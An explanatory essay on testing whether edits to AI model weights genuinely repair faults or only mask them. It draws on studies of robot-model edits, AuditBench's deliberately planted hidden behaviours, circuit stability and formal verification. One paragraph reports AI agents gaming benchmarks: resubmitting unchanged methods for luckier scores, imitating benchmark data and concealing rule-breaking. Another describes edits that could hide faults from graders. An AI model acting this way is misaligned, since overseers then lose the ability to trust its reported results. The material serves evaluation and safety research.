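*Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) tested an AI's weight edits on instructions the AI had not seen. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The robot could turn on a stove when given the standard instruction, but picked up a plate when the instruction called the stove a cooking appliance. In its most successful session, Astra changed the embeddings of 65 tokens, mostly by moving unfamiliar words closer to words the robot already handled. On 765 unseen rewordings, the success rate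 rose from 86.3 to 92.0 per cent. The edit turned 48 failures into successes and 4 successes into failures. Moving the same embeddings equally far in random directions lowered the rate slightly, to 85.2 per cent.

Astra's successful edit is easier to trust because, in 13 further sessions on other robot problems, Astra withdrew 12 of its final edits. The one it kept brought no significant improvement. However, Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier check of the successful edit on 200 held-out instructions found no significant gain, and they note that the later test on all 765 is not an independent replication.

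Held-out tests lose their value if the editor finds out what is in them or can retry until the score is good. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some concealed that they had broken a rule. People who want their edit to succeed face similar temptations, so someone outside the team should write and run the final tests. NIST has launched a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

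Independence matters most where human overseers cannot judge the model's outputs directly. Anyone can check whether a model still places the Space Needle in Seattle, but few people can tell whether a long security analysis omits an important flaw. A test of such work may instead measure how convincing it looks to the grader, and an editor who selects edits by that score could produce a model that hides the fault better. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. For harder tasks, testers can use problems whose answers they already know, such as finding security flaws they planted in software.

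### Calibrating tests on planted faults

The pass rates of 90 and 20 per cent were invented. To measure real ones, a tester needs edits already known to be repairs or masks, which means starting from a model with a planted fault. Liu and Chen did this for temporary patches by planting hidden pathways.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of models with planted faults for a related purpose. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second model write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that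 examined the model's internals helped less.

The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of investigations. When a model had learned it from example conversations and had also received the stronger training against confession, most of the tool's advantage disappeared. A test that performs well on one kind of planted fault may therefore perform badly on another.

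*AuditBench* measures how well investigators find a fault, not whether an edit has removed one, but testers could adapt it. Its 56 models all started as Llama 3.3 70B, so the original model could stand in for a perfectly repaired one. Testers could then hide the faults without fixing them, for example by training copies of the 56 models to behave well only on certain kinds of prompt, and count how many of these copies pass each test.

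They would need many masks. If 4 out of 20 passed, the true pass rate could plausibly be from 6 to 44 per cent. If an edit was equally likely to be a repair or a mask before the test, and 90 per cent of repairs pass, an edit that passed would then have a 67 to 94 per cent chance of being a repair. Planted faults may also be simpler than natural ones, so it would be prudent to plant them in several ways and use the highest pass rate for masks.

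Researchers have calibrated tests of circuits in much the same way. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues set three strict criteria. A circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should contain nothing relevant to the task, and the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. Two handwritten circuits fitted these criteria well, while four circuits discovered in trained transformers met them only in part. Because the tests gave sensible results on the handwritten circuits, the discovered circuits' failures probably reflect real shortcomings in those circuits.

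A score can also rank circuits wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests for this by altering known circuits by controlled amounts and checking whether a score still ranks the better of two versions higher. Someone who relies on a misleading score to choose what to edit might target the worse circuit.

### Statistical standards for mechanistic evidence

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis of the time tested many parts of the brain without correcting for chance, it found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. In one demonstration, a probe on an untrained language model with random weights classified film reviews as positive or negative better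 than chance.

The paper separates several problems that call for different remedies. Results can vary with the sample or the random seed, which more data and proper corrections help address. A researcher may also measure one thing and claim another, for instance by assuming that the model uses information because a probe can read it. The hardest problem, as with the XOR network, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well. More data of the same kind will not distinguish between them, so the researcher has to find an intervention for which they predict different results.

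The paper's main practical advice is to make controls such as random-weight networks routine. These need not take much computation. Some require a single run of the model, and 20 random versions are enough to reach the conventional 5 per cent significance level. The paper calls this a low bar, because doing better than a random network does not rule out other explanations of the trained one. It also recommends that researchers report their uncertainty and list every explanation that still fits instead of picking one.

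Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found in an unchanged model vary. They drew 100 random resamples of the same prompts and searched for a circuit with each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

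The search settings mattered even more. In a small Llama model, on a task of choosing a later year, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only 3 connections. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, with error rates of 19 and 20 per cent.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A stable circuit can still be wrong, because a method with a consistent bias would find the same wrong circuit every time. An editor should therefore repeat the edit using targets from several resamples and check whether the recovery test results agree.

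### Behaviour, mechanism or proof?

Researchers disagree about what evidence should decide whether a fix has worked. Chen and colleagues come closest to holding that behavioural evidence is enough, at least for well-understood faults. They judge a fix by benchmarks chosen in advance and do not require an explanation of what changed inside the model. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. *AuditBench* offers some support, since questioning a model revealed more than examining its internals did. But Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the ten faults they measured and do not claim to have shown that the old mechanisms were gone.

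Eftekharizadeh argues that behaviour alone cannot settle some questions. For example, if a model's explanation never mentions the expert's opinion, the transcript cannot show whether the model used it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar argument about input-output tests in general. Both works are equally critical of mechanistic evidence that lacks proper controls. This criticism is more pressing because circuits are unstable, and a mechanistic test that most masks would pass adds as little evidence as a weak behavioural test.

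Supporters of formal verification want proof because it covers every input in a defined set, while a fault that testing misses may still appear on an untested input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in vision models and prove that each circuit matches the full model throughout a continuous range of inputs. Such a range might include every image that differs from a given photograph by less than a certain amount. Nobody can yet do this for everything a user might type into a large chat model, so supporters of formal verification aim for guarantees over bounded sets of inputs.

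The robot edit has a simple guarantee of this kind. Astra changed 65 rows of a table with 257,152 rows, and the model reads only the rows for the tokens in its instruction. If an instruction contains none of the edited tokens, every later computation receives the same numbers as before, so the same camera images and random noise must produce the same action. In the held-out trials, the outcome did not change for any of the 430 instructions without an edited token. The guarantee limits side effects, but it does not show that the edit works on the other 335 instructions, where the robot still failed 12.5 per cent of the time.

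A guarantee is also useful only for the inputs it covers. AlphaEdit's guarantee for keys from Wikipedia, for example, did not protect a model's mathematical ability. Proving that a model is free of a fault also requires defining the fault precisely, which is feasible for a forbidden word but much harder for deception.

The right kind of evidence depends on the claim. Behavioural tests can show that a model gives biased answers to fewer than 1 per cent of requests of a certain kind. To claim that the bias won't return after further training, the developer has to train the model further and test it again, but doesn't need to understand the mechanism. Mechanistic evidence is more valuable when the developer has to predict the model's behaviour in situations that nobody can test. Even then, it deserves weight only if edits known to hide a fault without fixing it have failed the same mechanistic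 test.

### Setting the bar by the stakes

How sure a developer needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that relying on an edit brings a benefit B if it is a repair and a loss L if it is a mask. Relying on it is worthwhile on average only if the probability of repair is greater than

L / (B + L)

A developer should trust an edited model only if the edit is likely enough to have fixed the cause of the fault. How likely depends on the loss from trusting an edit that only hid the fault, compared with the benefit of trusting one that fixed it. If the two are equal, any probability above 50 per cent is enough. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99 per cent. Suppose the developer starts at 50 per cent and runs independent tests that a real fix passes 90 per cent of the time and a hidden fault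 passes 20 per cent of the time. Passing three would raise the probability to 98.9 per cent, just short of the highest threshold. A fourth pass would exceed it, but real tests are rarely independent, so the developer would probably need more than four.

The loss comes from what the developer does because it trusts the edit. A company might install an edit that probably only hides the fault, keep its old safeguards, and lose very little if the fault returns. It would take a much greater risk if it dropped human review of hiring decisions because it believed the bias was gone. Publishing the weights also increases the risk, because the company cannot recall them.

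In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. The guidance is as relevant to an edited model's scores as to any other model's, but a benchmark score does not show whether the old mechanism survives. Researchers suggested the 0.8 threshold for stable circuits as a guide for choosing what to edit, not for judging the edit's result.

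A developer can set criteria for accepting an edit before starting work on it. For the hiring model, it might require no biased decisions in 3,000 independent trials written by outsiders, though the true rate could still be about 0.1 per cent. It might also require that retraining the edited model on unrelated text bring back no more bias than the same retraining produces in a model that never had the fault. If the edit fails either test, the developer should reject it and have outsiders write new trials for the next attempt.
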